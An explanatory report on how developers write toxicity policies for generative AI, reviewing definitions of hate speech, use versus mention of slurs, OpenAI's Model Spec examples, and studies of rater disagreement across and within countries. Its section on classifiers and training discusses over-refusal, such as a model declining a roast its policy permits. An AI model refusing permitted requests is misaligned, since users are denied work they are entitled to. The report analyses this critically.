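# Setting toxicity policies for generative AI when cultures disagree about what is toxic

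## What is a toxic output, and what must a policy decide about it?

A generative language model writes text in response to requests, and some of that text can be rude, insulting, hateful or demeaning. Researchers call this quality toxicity. The developer, which trains the model, and the deployer, which builds a product or service on it, have to decide how much toxicity to accept (one company can be both). They write those decisions down in a toxicity policy, which specifies which toxic outputs the model may produce, in which contexts, and how it responds otherwise.

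### Toxicity, hate speech and offensiveness

Toxicity is a broad label, and researchers define it differently. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) calls it "inherently complex and subjective". *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) counts hate speech, abusive language and sexual harassment as toxic, along with aggressive swearing that targets no social group. Perspective API, a popular service for scoring comments, defines toxicity by whether a remark is likely to make someone leave a discussion.

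Hate speech is a narrower category. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* defines it as communication that attacks a person or group, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, gender or another "identity factor". A protected characteristic is such an attribute when a rule lists it as one people may not be attacked for. The UN excludes speech about states, public officials, religious leaders and tenets of faith. It also acknowledges that international human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech, and legal tests differ from country to country.

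A text is offensive if it can upset or insult people, and merely offensive if it does not also attack anyone for a protected characteristic. *SMARTER* (2025), which collects definitions from several datasets of toxic text, gives a similar definition: rude, hurtful or obscene language that upsets or embarrasses people, whoever they are.

Suppose a student asks for feedback on an essay and the model replies, "This is lazy drivel and you should be ashamed of it." That reply would be toxic under most definitions, but it is not hate speech, because it attacks no group. Now suppose a user asks for a paragraph on immigration and the model writes, "We have great affection for our northern neighbours. History suggests they are simply happier when others make the decisions." The wording is polite, but the paragraph implies that a whole people is inferior. It fits two of the dataset categories in *SMARTER*,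 "implicit hate" (coded or indirect disparagement) and "inferiority language". A filter for rude wording would block the essay feedback and allow the paragraph, although only the paragraph fits the UN's definition of hate speech.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* discusses four things that the legal scholar Robert Post has proposed a definition of hate speech can rest on: the harm the speech does, the ideas it conveys, the words it uses, and the injury to its target's dignity. A definition based on words is easy for software to apply, but a word list misses "Arabs out of France", which contains no slur, and flags reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves without hostility. A definition based on ideas can cover "Arabs out of France", but whoever applies it must then decide whether it also covers "Only French Nationals should occupy France",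 which conveys roughly the same idea less abrasively and which many readers would find odious and many would not. Post concludes that people should choose a definition for what they want it to achieve. That seems right for companies too, since a definition that suits a criminal court need not suit a homework assistant.

### How an output differs from a post

Social media companies have long written such rules for text that their users post. The University of Chicago's *Moderation at the Crossroads*, based on a study of 14 generative AI products, explains that a message board checks only what people upload, while an AI tool has to check both the instructions it gets and its own responses.

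Generative AI differs from a hosting platform first in who writes the toxic text. A platform can point to the user who wrote an insult, but an AI developer's own system writes the insult, sometimes without anyone wanting it. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found that even non-toxic prompts can lead to subtly toxic outputs, so screening prompts would not be enough.

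Most outputs also come on request, and for a single reader. That makes some insults harmless, such as a comic "roast" that users order for themselves. It does less to excuse text about other people. In one example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, a user wants fresh taunts for a schoolmate who is gay. The reader is content and the target is someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates "assaultive" hate speech, which a speaker throws at its target, from "propagandistic" hate speech, which often circulates within the speaker's own group. A model that abuses its user produces the assaultive kind. A model that drafts a leaflet for a user and some like-minded friends produces propaganda, and the pleasure of its first reader is no defence. (The line blurs in practice, since a leaflet can also reach the people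 it disparages.)

The model also has more options than a moderator. A moderator mostly decides whether a finished text stays up, while a model has not written anything yet, so it can answer part of the request, change the wording, add context or offer something different.

### Using a word and mentioning it

A model might use the same racial slur when it quotes a 1930s poster in a history lesson, writes dialogue for a bigoted character in a novel, or insults the user in a quarrel. A filter that only checks for listed words treats all three outputs alike, though hardly any people would.

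The philosophical distinction between using a word and mentioning it explains much of the difference. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples "Bananas have a peel," which uses the word, and "'Bananas' has 7 letters," which mentions it. The history lesson mentions the slur, while the quarrel uses it. The novel doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the character uses the slur but the writer only depicts someone who would.

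Rules that ignore the distinction can punish people for objecting to a slur. *How quotation and referential intentions modulate the derogatory force of slur utterances* (2024) describes a Wisconsin school district that had a zero-tolerance policy on racial slurs. The district fired a Black security guard who repeated a slur while telling a student not to call him that.

Still, a quoted slur can hurt people, and the same paper reviews a dispute about why. On one account, slurs are prohibited words, and breaking the prohibition offends people even when the word is quoted. Rival accounts attribute the offence to the slur's contemptuous meaning, which many philosophers think quotation suspends. The paper itself argues that any utterance of a slur can cause "affective" offence, an emotional reaction, while "moral" offence depends on somebody using the word to refer to people. In a direct quotation,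 the person quoted can be the one using it that way, which is why the 1930s poster may still wound a student who sees it in a lesson. A policy-maker could prevent that distress by banning the word entirely, but this would also rule out the lesson. Banning only hostile use would allow the lesson, but the policy-maker would have to accept that it may distress some students.

OpenAI asks for critical framing when a model quotes hateful content. In another *Model Spec* example, a user requests a piece of extremist propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites", with an explanation of why it is harmful. The acceptable answer labels the quotation as propaganda and explains how it dehumanises. The unacceptable answer also quotes propaganda and gives the decade, but adds only that the slogan was common at the time. Requiring critical framing is sensible in a classroom, but it fits fiction less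 well, since a novelist may not want a narrator to correct the villain. OpenAI's rule on hateful content names "critical, analytical, or otherwise educational contexts" but does not mention novels.

### The four decisions

Any toxicity policy must decide what counts as toxic, whom the rules protect, which contexts change the answer, and what the model does instead of producing toxic output.

Small differences in a policy's wording can change which outputs count as toxic. *Jagged Judges* (2026) has a language model judge texts against a written toxicity policy. One of the policy's categories is content that mocks or trivialises the "experiences, beliefs, or characteristics of identity groups", which could include a joke about a religious doctrine. The same joke is not hate speech under the UN's definition, which does not cover tenets of faith. A developer that adopts either text therefore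 takes a position on religious satire, perhaps without noticing. The judge can also rate texts from 1 to 5, with 3 for texts on which a reasonable reviewer could see the case for either verdict. Someone still has to decide how to handle the texts rated 3.

Whom the rules protect depends on the list of characteristics and on how the policy treats individuals. OpenAI bars hateful content about protected groups outright, and no deployer or user can switch that rule off. Its rule against abusing individuals is only a default. When a user who is "a short and balding computer science professor" asks for a roast, the model should deliver one, and OpenAI marks a refusal as a violation. A pair of flat-share adverts shows how much hangs on the list. Asked for an advert that says "no white people", the model should write the advert without the exclusion; asked for one that says "no parents", it should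 comply. OpenAI's list runs through race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability and then ends in "etc.", so a reader has to guess about an insult to someone's caste. (These examples come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI updated the document on August 18, 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) do not list hateful content among the changes.)

Context can make a text acceptable when it would otherwise break the rules. Under the policy in *Jagged Judges*, academic discussion, direct quotation for analysis and genuine questions about sensitive topics are not inherently toxic. OpenAI also allows the model to translate, summarise or classify sensitive text that the user supplies, as long as it adds no new disallowed material. Without that exception, a moderator could not ask the model for help reading abuse in a foreign language. But the model usually learns the context from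 the person making the request, who may be lying.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways OpenAI taught GPT-5 to respond. The model can answer directly, give a "safe-completion" that covers only as much of the request as the rules permit, or refuse with a brief reason and a constructive alternative. The user who wanted taunts for a gay schoolmate gets the third response, in which the model declines to write taunts about anyone's identity and offers to think up jokes that put nobody down. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that also replaces the bare refusal with explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method keeps the refusal but makes it more useful.

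### Where a policy takes effect

A written rule has no effect until somebody builds it into the system. *Moderating Synthetic Content* lists several places where companies do this, including fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model), system prompts (standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) and filters that run after the model writes its answer. Companies also publish rules for users.

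Training goes deepest. In the method that Yuan and colleagues describe, every safety-related request belongs to a category, and each category has its own written specification of safe and unsafe outputs. The researchers show a model the request together with the specification, tell it to consult the specification, and record its reasoning and its answer. A second model, acting as judge, weeds out the unsafe answers. The researchers then train on the remaining examples but leave the specification out of the request, so that the model learns to reason from rules it can no longer see. In a later stage they score each new answer with the reward

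r = h × s

where s runs from 0 (a severe or definite violation) to 1 (full compliance) and h, also from 0 to 1, measures how much the answer helps the user. With invented numbers, a perfectly obliging set of taunts scores 1 × 0 = 0, a curt refusal might score 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and a refusal with a good alternative 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The multiplication is what pushes the model away from both the taunts and the curt refusal. OpenAI found that models trained this way were more helpful, and safer on requests that could serve good or bad ends. Its test used about 9,000 requests from ChatGPT, some of which concerned hate speech, but more than half concerned illicit wrongdoing, so the results are weaker evidence about insults than about crime.

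The deployer's instructions come next. A tutoring service for children can tell the model never to swear, and a comedy app can ask it to be cruel to consenting adults. Such instructions can change the rules the developer has left as defaults, but not the ones it has fixed. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) points out that the Model Spec describes the model and not the whole product, which also has monitoring and policy enforcement. A filter can therefore still block an answer that the model's rules permit.

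That filter is often a classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories such as toxic and not toxic, usually by giving each a score. The operator picks a threshold and treats every text above it as toxic. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, for example, singles out outputs that score 0.8 or more. A false positive is a harmless text that the system treats as toxic, and a false negative is a toxic text that it treats as harmless. For a given classifier, lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. The generative model can make a related error called over-refusal, which is turning down a request that its own policy allows. Declining to roast the balding professor is over-refusal under OpenAI's rules but would be correct under a policy that banned all personal insults.

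Gligorić and colleagues measured both classifier errors on the hardest sort of text, hateful statements paired with replies that repeat their words to rebut them. Perspective's toxicity score flagged 20% of the replies as toxic and missed 37% of the hateful statements. GPT-4, a leading model at the time but long since superseded, flagged 9% of the replies and missed 20% of the statements. The margins of error are five to nine percentage points, but it is fairly clear that the errors come from confusing the mention of words with their use. Across hate speech and misinformation together, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16% of the replies where it had also made this mistake, and under 5% where it had not. Prompts that taught the distinction reduced the errors.

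The researchers could count these mistakes because experts had written the replies to counter hate, so the replies were already known to be harmless. No one has settled in advance whether a joke about a doctrine or a slur in a novel is harmless, and readers disagree about whether flagging one is a mistake.

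## How much do judgements of toxicity differ between countries?

People in different countries judge the same texts differently. These differences are too regular to be chance, but they are much smaller than the differences between individuals. The evidence comes from studies that compare how raters in several countries label the same texts for toxicity. Most of these texts are comments posted online, although a 2026 analysis also covers chatbot conversations and AI-generated images.

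### The same comments in 21 countries

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) recruited 4,309 raters in 21 countries and grouped the countries into eight regions. Each rater scored 40 of 4,554 English comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". At least three raters from every region scored each comment.

The researchers deliberately picked divisive comments from two collections by Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API. Earlier raters had scored the comments for toxicity. Half of the chosen comments had scores near the midpoint, so those raters had probably disagreed about them. Another 40% mentioned a gender, a sexual orientation or a religion. The results therefore show how regions differ over hard cases, and probably overstate how much people would disagree about a model's everyday outputs.

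The main analysis of these ratings, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023), found substantial differences between regions, but people within the same region also disagreed a great deal. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, raters from the same region scored between 0.09 and 0.14, only slightly higher than the 0.09 to 0.11 for raters from different regions. The gap varied by region. North Americans agreed with each other 1.31 times as much as they agreed with outsiders, while people in the Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries) agreed with each other no more than with outsiders (a ratio of 1.00).

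Davani and colleagues also gave every rater a questionnaire about six moral values: care, equality, proportionality, authority, loyalty and purity. Care (not harming others) and purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination) partly accounted for the differences between regions. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, concludes from this work that moral values influence judgements of offensiveness more than geography does. That may be right for individuals, but groups based on moral values vary widely in how much their members agree. When Davani and colleagues grouped raters into six clusters by moral profile, one cluster had an agreement score of 0.18, higher than any region. Another scored only 0.07, and its members agreed with each other less than with outsiders.

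Raters disagreed most about comments that mentioned social groups. The average spread of verdicts was 0.47 for these comments, compared with 0.41 for comments picked from the middle of the toxicity scale and 0.31 for comments with a moral tone. In one of the most divisive comments, the writer asked whether growing American support for abortion and same-sex marriage could "change God's law an iota". Most raters found it offensive in the Arab, Indian, Latin American and North American regions, but not in Western Europe, Oceania, the Sinosphere or sub-Saharan Africa. The split doesn't seem to follow a simple religious or political line. A region could have as few as three raters, so one different person could have reversed its verdict, and such examples are best read as illustrations.

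The raters all said they read and wrote English well, which makes them unusual in many of the 21 countries. Oddly, people in North America, Oceania and Western Europe were the most likely to say they didn't understand a comment (about 6% of the time, against 2–4% elsewhere). Raters in other regions may have guessed more often, in which case some of the regional differences reflect comprehension rather than values. The team warns against using its results to set platform policies, because a group that is quicker to call things offensive doesn't necessarily need different rules.

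### Five countries that share a language

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, reduced the language problem by comparing how people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States rated the same English posts. Of the 1,580 posts in their dataset, CREHate, 980 came from an existing collection that mostly reflects North America. They found the other 600 on Reddit and YouTube by searching for terms that people in the four countries besides the United States had named as locally hateful. Five raters from each country labelled every post as hate or not hate, and the majority decided the country's label. All raters first read the United Nations' definition of hate speech, so they were at least meant to apply the same rule.

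All five countries gave the same label to 56.2% of the posts, and four of the five agreed on another 25.5%. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% of posts on average, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain.

These figures need a baseline, because any two panels of five people will disagree about some posts. To get one, the researchers pooled the 25 verdicts on each post, drew two panels of five at random, and compared the panels' majority labels across the whole dataset, repeating this 100,000 times. The random panels disagreed on about 19% of posts, compared with 21% for two actual countries. Most of the disagreement between countries is therefore what one would expect between any two small panels.

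The extra two percentage points are unlikely to be due to chance, but the results vary a lot between countries. Singapore and South Africa fall seven points below the baseline, while Australia and Britain are almost three points above it. The baseline may also be too low, because each random panel mixes people from several countries and so already includes some cultural disagreement. Two panels drawn from the same country would probably agree more often. Lee and colleagues also found that agreement fell as the "cultural distance" between two countries rose, but five countries make only ten pairs, so this is suggestive at best.

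Local knowledge also affects judgements. Average agreement was 80.5% on the older, mostly American posts and 76.2% on the newly collected ones. One post from Singapore complains that Malays, a large minority there, act "holier than thou". The Australian and British panels called it hate, but the Singaporean panel did not. Every panel except the South African one called a joke about why people planted trees in Harlem hate, possibly because the South African raters didn't know that Harlem is a historically Black neighbourhood. Learning this might change a rater's mind. More information would not obviously bring the Australian and Singaporean panels together, since Singaporeans presumably already know more about Malays than Australians do.

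Lee and colleagues examined a sample of 400 posts on which the countries disagreed to find out why. They attributed 44.3% of the disagreement to ambiguity and 37.5% to subjectivity. Sarcasm was the most common single cause, followed by personal bias on divisive topics. These causes are the researchers' interpretations of the posts, since nobody asked the raters to explain their decisions. The two people who sorted the posts also disagreed fairly often before discussing their differences.

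Within each country, CREHate's raters agreed much more than D3CODE's, with agreement scores of 0.34 to 0.46. The two studies aren't directly comparable, since D3CODE selected divisive comments and offered five answers instead of two. Still, only half of D3CODE's raters received any definition, and it seems plausible that a shared definition and a yes-or-no question removed some of the disagreement in CREHate.

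### Which harms are worst?

A policy also has to say which outputs matter most. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam about 66 kinds of harmful content. Professional translators put the survey into a main language of each country. (Other projects translate the texts themselves, as RTP-LX does with toxic prompts.)

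The researchers measured severity by asking respondents to set amounts of money. For dehumanising hate speech, for example, respondents imagined a Facebook post saying that people from a certain country are insects. They named the fine they would impose on whoever posted it and the sum Facebook should spend to remove it ahead of other content, and could enter any number, including zero. Each person rated a random half of the 66 kinds, which gave about 100 ratings per kind in each country.

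In every country, people judged a few kinds of content to be far worse than the rest, with severity rising roughly exponentially from the mildest kind to the worst. Countries differed significantly on which kinds were worst. A global company could therefore expect users everywhere to want clear priorities, but users in different countries would disagree about what those priorities should be.

The survey can't show which country is strictest overall. The researchers rescaled each person's answers so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 550,000, which made rupiah comparable with dollars. This keeps the order and relative size of a person's answers but removes any general tendency to punish heavily or lightly. The 66 kinds also go well beyond toxicity (revenge porn is one), so some of the variation is unrelated to insults or hate.

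People who agree that something is harmful can want different things done about it. The University of Michigan's *More harm perceived globally regarding online harassment* reports that, compared with Americans, people in most of the other countries studied were more supportive of compensation, apologies and naming the offender, and less supportive of removing content or banning users. A chatbot can't pay compensation, but the finding suggests that people who rate content as very harmful don't necessarily want it deleted.

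### Separating culture from age, gender and ethnicity

If a study's Indian raters are mostly young men and its American raters are mostly older women, a difference between the two countries might really be a difference between ages or genders. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) reanalysed existing data to try to separate these influences.

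The reanalysis began with a search for safety datasets that returned 1,062 candidate records. Only eight of the datasets recorded both where the raters came from and basic demographics such as age and gender. Three of the eight are D3CODE, CREHate and the survey by Jiang and colleagues, so the reanalysis is only partly new evidence. Of the other five, DICES-990 and PRISM contain chatbot conversations, DIVE and CulturalFrames contain AI-generated images, and NLPositionality contains possible hate speech. Half of the eight concern what AI systems produce, which is closer to a developer's problem than old social media comments are.

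The researchers grouped countries into cultural zones using the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world about their values since the 1980s. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found that two dimensions capture over 70% of the variation between countries in the answers. One runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority) to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security and are associated with low trust in outsiders, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance and participation in decisions. The two dimensions form a map of countries, and each cultural zone is a set of countries grouped together on it. The zones don't strictly follow geography. The Philippines, for example, is in the Latin American zone.

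When a dataset offered a choice, the researchers assigned raters to zones by country of birth or longest residence, because a recent immigrant may not yet share local values. Country of birth predicted ratings better than current residence in PRISM, the only dataset where both varied widely.

They then fitted a multilevel model, a kind of regression that breaks each rating into parts. In simplified form:

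rating = overall average + rater + item + remainder

The rater term captures how strict or lenient one person is across everything they rate, and the item term captures how bad a text or image looks to raters in general. The researchers added terms for age, gender and (where available) ethnicity, and then a term for cultural zone. If adding zone improves the model's predictions by more than chance would explain, zone carries information about ratings that those demographics don't.

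Zone passed this test in six of the eight datasets. The table shows how much adding zone to a model that already included demographics reduced the variance between raters, which measures how widely they differ in strictness. The last column gives the results of a separate test for items that only one cultural group finds unsafe.

| Dataset | What people rated | Did zone improve on demographics? | Variance between raters removed | Items only one group finds unsafe |
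|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3CODE | Online comments | Yes | 4.8% | 10.9% |
| CREHate | Online posts | Yes | 1.1% | 11.1% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Kinds of harmful content | Yes | 3.2% | 3.0% (2 of 66) |
| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | Yes | 6.5% | 13.1% |
| PRISM | Chatbot conversations | Yes | 1.1% | Not calculated |
| CulturalFrames | AI-generated images | Yes | 18.5% | Not calculated |
| DIVE | AI-generated images | No | None | 13.9% |
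| NLPositionality | Possible hate speech | No | 2.1% | 11.1% (1 of 9) |

On average, adding zone removed 4.64% of the variance between raters. CulturalFrames accounts for half of that average, which would be about 2.7% without it. CulturalFrames is also a weak test, because the raters from each culture judged their own set of images. PRISM has a similar problem, since each person rated their own conversation. In both datasets, the effect of zone might partly reflect differences in what people rated.

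D3CODE and CulturalFrames don't record ethnicity, so their estimates of the effect of zone may include some of the effect of ethnicity. In DIVE, which does record it, zone predicted ratings by itself but added nothing once the model included demographics. The evidence for an independent effect of culture is still fairly good, because the effect also appears in CREHate, DICES-990 and the survey by Jiang and colleagues, where people rated the same material and the model controls for ethnicity. But the effect is small. Even without demographics in the model, zone accounted for only about 5% of the variance between D3CODE's raters.

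### Items that only one group finds unsafe

A small average effect could still matter if it is concentrated in a few outputs that one culture finds hateful and everyone else finds harmless. Saakyan and colleagues designed a test to find such outputs.

For this they divided the values map into four groups, according to whether values are secular or traditional and whether they emphasize survival or self-expression. An item counts as "culturally sensitive" if one group probably finds it unsafe and the other three probably don't. Each group needs at least three raters for the item, and they can't all be of the same gender or age group.

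One example is a D3CODE comment that begins "Disgusting!" and asks how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church will need "to wise up". None of the eight raters in the secular, self-expression group found it offensive, but all five in the traditional, self-expression group did.

The raters are a sample, so the test estimates the probability that a majority of the whole group would object. It starts from a uniform prior, which treats every share of objectors from 0% to 100% as equally likely. If k of n raters object, the updated distribution for that share is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and H is the probability that the true share is above one half.

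For the secular group, k = 0 and n = 8, so H = 0.5⁹, or about 0.002. For the traditional group, k = 5 and n = 5, so H = 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 0.98. The score for a group is the chance that its majority objects, multiplied by the chance for every other group that its majority does not. If only these two groups have enough raters to count, the traditional group's score is

0.98 × (1 − 0.002) ≈ 0.98

The test flags an item when one group's score is above 0.5, so this comment qualifies easily.

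The objection can also come from the other side. A post in CREHate congratulates Uganda on "fighting back against violent homosexuality". Eleven of 15 raters in the secular, self-expression group called it hate, but only one of five in the secular, survival group did. The same calculation gives a score of about 0.86.

Roughly 10% of items qualified in most of the datasets. In D3CODE, 485 items qualified, and the traditional, survival group alone objected to 289 of them. This group was also the one that most often objected alone in DICES-990 and DIVE. Part of the reason may be that it objects more in general. It found about 60% of D3CODE's comments offensive, compared with 48% for the secular, self-expression group. But the secular, self-expression group alone objected to 126 comments, so a company that consulted only the strictest group on average would miss some comments that offend other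 groups.

### How solid is the 10%?

The 10% is a share of all the items the researchers could test, not only the unsafe ones. It also depends on the cut-off. If a score has to exceed 0.7 instead of 0.5, the average falls from 10.5% to 3.4%, and at 0.9 it is 0.4%. The researchers chose the lower cut-off because they think missing an unsafe item is a serious error. For the same reason, in most of the datasets they counted any rating other than "completely safe" as unsafe, even if the rater found the comment only slightly offensive.

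Small groups are a bigger worry. Suppose two groups have identical views, and half the people in each would object to a certain text. If three raters from each group vote, the test will flag the text about 22% of the time by chance. If only a fifth of each group would object, the figure is about 11%. These are worst-case figures, because three raters is the minimum and many groups had more, but some of the 10% must still be noise. A comparison with randomly mixed groups, like the one Lee and colleagues made, would help show how much.

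Datasets with more raters per item seem to have a larger share of items still flagged at the stricter cut-off of 0.7. The share is 7.5% in DICES-990 (about 52 raters per item), 5.6% in DIVE (32), 3.4% in D3CODE (30) and 2.6% in CREHate (26). We would expect this pattern if having few raters per item inflates the count, and it suggests that some items really are disputed between cultures. The survey by Jiang and colleagues is an exception, with hundreds of ratings per item and few flags, but its items are broad kinds of harm rather than particular texts.

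Raters also contradict themselves, and did so about 25% of the time across four language tasks in research cited by Xu and Jurgens. If the same person may answer differently on another day, a two-to-one vote is weak evidence of a culture's views.

Finally, country is a crude stand-in for culture. DICES-990 compares only India and the United States, so in that dataset "traditional, survival values" means the views of Indian raters. Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge that the four groups can combine places as different as the Confucian and Orthodox European zones, and that values vary within a country, where region, race and politics also divide people. They call their result a rough estimate, which seems fair. The evidence supports a range, from a few per cent to a tenth of the items in datasets like these, better than any single figure.

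They recommend recruiting raters by value group as well as by age, gender and ethnicity. They also warn that always siding with the group that objects could lead to over-refusal and censorship.

### Can a language model stand in for the raters?

Asking a language model how each culture would react would be much cheaper than recruiting people in dozens of countries, but early results were discouraging. In Lee and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 matched the American labels for 80.6% of the posts but the Singaporean labels for only 74.7%. When asked whether a post was hateful "in Singapore", it matched the Singaporean labels slightly less often, for 73.3% of the posts.

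Saakyan and colleagues tested newer models on 7,119 items from D3CODE, CREHate and DICES-990. They trained two small models, DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B, on part of the human ratings. They gave two others, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini-3 Flash, a description of the four value groups and asked them to answer as a member of each. On CREHate and DICES-990, all four models beat a baseline that labels everything unsafe. They did not beat it consistently on D3CODE, the only one of the three datasets with ratings from all four groups. They did worst on the secular, survival group and the traditional, self-expression group, where they performed about as well as the baseline or worse. These were small or inexpensive models, so the strongest current ones might do better, but a developer would need to check them against human ratings before relying on them.

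Finding disputed items was easier than predicting who would object. The researchers trained the two small models to tell the 485 culturally sensitive comments in D3CODE from 485 that all the groups considered safe. Gemma reached an F1 score of 0.72 and DeBERTa 0.71. (F1 combines the share of disputed items a model finds with the share of its picks that are right, and 1 is perfect.) Labelling every comment as disputed would score 0.67, so the improvement is modest, and DeBERTa's could be due to chance. Models trained on D3CODE did poorly at spotting disputed items in the other two datasets.

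Saakyan and colleagues suggest using such a model to decide which items to send to a culturally mixed panel when money is short. This is sensible because people still make the judgement. But half the items in the test set were disputed, while in the full datasets the share is nearer one in ten, so many of the items a developer sends to the panel will probably be ones that nobody disputes.

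## Why do people in the same country disagree about the same words?

Living in the same country does little to make people agree about toxicity. Researchers have found five sources of disagreement within a country: whether a rater belongs to the group a text is about, the dialect of the text, reclaimed slurs, missing context, and the rater's own beliefs. These can shift average ratings, but a rater's demographics don't help much in predicting what that person will think. Most of the evidence comes from the United States.

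### Belonging to the targeted group

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) compared toxicity ratings from in-group raters, who belong to the group a post is about, with ratings from out-group raters, who don't. The study recruited 828 people in the United States to rate posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. The 2,520 original posts come from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minorities. Three in-group and three out-group raters judged how toxic each post would be to the group it was about, from 1 (benign) to 5 (extremely toxic), and scores above 3 counted as toxic.

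The in-group and out-group disagreed on 27.5% of posts. The researchers call a disagreement "missed harm" when only the in-group finds the post toxic, and "amplified harm" when only the out-group does. Amplified harm was more common overall, especially for posts about women and about LGBTQ+, Jewish and Black people. Missed harm was more common for posts about Asian people, and the two were about equally common for posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people.

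So outsiders aren't always less sensitive than the people a text is about. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans may have become more alert to insults against some groups and now overestimate the harm. The question may also contribute, because out-group raters had to guess how other people would feel, and unsure raters may lean toward rating a text as harmful.

Some of the 27.5% is noise, like most of the disagreement between Lee and colleagues' national panels. But noise alone would make missed and amplified harm about equally common, so the lopsided results for particular groups are better evidence than the overall figure that group membership matters.

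The two errors are named as if the in-group is right, and the team recommends in-group verdicts as the gold standard for training classifiers. Its own results support this only weakly. A small Llama model matched the in-group verdict on 75.2% of 669 test posts when trained on in-group labels, 74.9% when trained on everyone's labels, and 72.3% when trained on out-group labels. The difference between the first two is about two posts, even though the test counted in-group verdicts as correct. All three versions beat Perspective API, which matched on 58.6%. Labeling every post harmless would have done about as well as Perspective API, since about 60% of the posts are non-toxic.

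### Dialect

African American English is a family of dialects used by many Black Americans and some other people. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two widely used collections of labelled tweets. The more a tweet's vocabulary resembled African American English, the more likely raters were to have labelled it offensive (a correlation of 0.42 in one collection) or abusive (0.35 in the other). Classifiers trained on these labels showed the same pattern.

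A correlation doesn't prove the raters were wrong. One of the collections began with a search for terms from a hate speech database, which may have pulled in reclaimed slurs. The researchers therefore ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets and three separate groups of raters. The first group saw only the text, the second was also told which dialect the tweet was in, and the third was told to consider the author's likely race.

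| What raters considered | Tweets "offensive to anyone" | Tweets "offensive to you" |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Text and dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Text and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The figures are for tweets in African American English. The words were the same in every row, so the drop must come from what raters believed about the speaker, though for personal offence only the effect of considering race was statistically significant. About three quarters of raters described themselves as white, and some raters may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Raters also expected others to take offence much more often than they took offence themselves, which fits the idea that out-group raters in *ModelCitizens* were being cautious.

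In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), Black and white raters in an American sample gave similar offensiveness scores to tweets in a dialect that the white raters don't speak. Sap and colleagues had expected Black raters to find the tweets less offensive, which would have fit the obvious explanation that white raters misread the dialect. The comparison rests on five tweets and about 80 Black raters, so it could have missed a small difference. Still, telling raters about the speaker has better support as a remedy than simply hiring raters of a different race.

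### Reclaimed slurs

In-group raters should be most useful for judging reclaimed slurs, because outsiders may not know how a community uses its own words. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people about three slurs: the n-word, the b-word and the f-word (here the slur for gay men). The raters were Black people, women or LGBTQIA+ people, and each chose a slur that their own community had reclaimed. For each slur, six to nine people judged 100 online texts, mostly tweets. They said whether the slur was derogatory and whether they would want a moderation system to report the text as hate speech, first assuming that the author belonged to the group and then assuming that the author did not.

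Raters from the same community agreed little with one another. The table gives their agreement scores, where 0 again means no better than chance. The last two columns give the average gap between Perspective's "identity attack" score and the share of raters who would report the text.

| Slur | Agreement: is it derogatory? | Agreement: report an in-group author? | Agreement: report an outsider? | Perspective's gap, in-group author | Perspective's gap, outsider |
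|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-word | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| n-word | 0.19 | 0.17 | −0.06 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

Agreement was lower still when raters had to say how a slur was reclaimed. They could choose "pride" (a dignified name for the group, as "queer" can be), "insular" (camaraderie among members) or neither. All the raters gave the same answer for only 3–7% of texts, and that answer was nearly always "neither". Some raters found the distinction hard to apply, so part of this disagreement may come from the question itself.

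Interviews with seven of the raters suggest why people who shared an identity still disagreed. One trans interviewee felt that the f-word belonged to cisgender gay men because they had reclaimed it. On that view, "LGBTQIA+" is too broad a category to determine who is an insider. An interviewee who had rated the b-word texts said that younger speakers are more likely to use the word in a reclaimed way, while older ones tend to use it as an insult.

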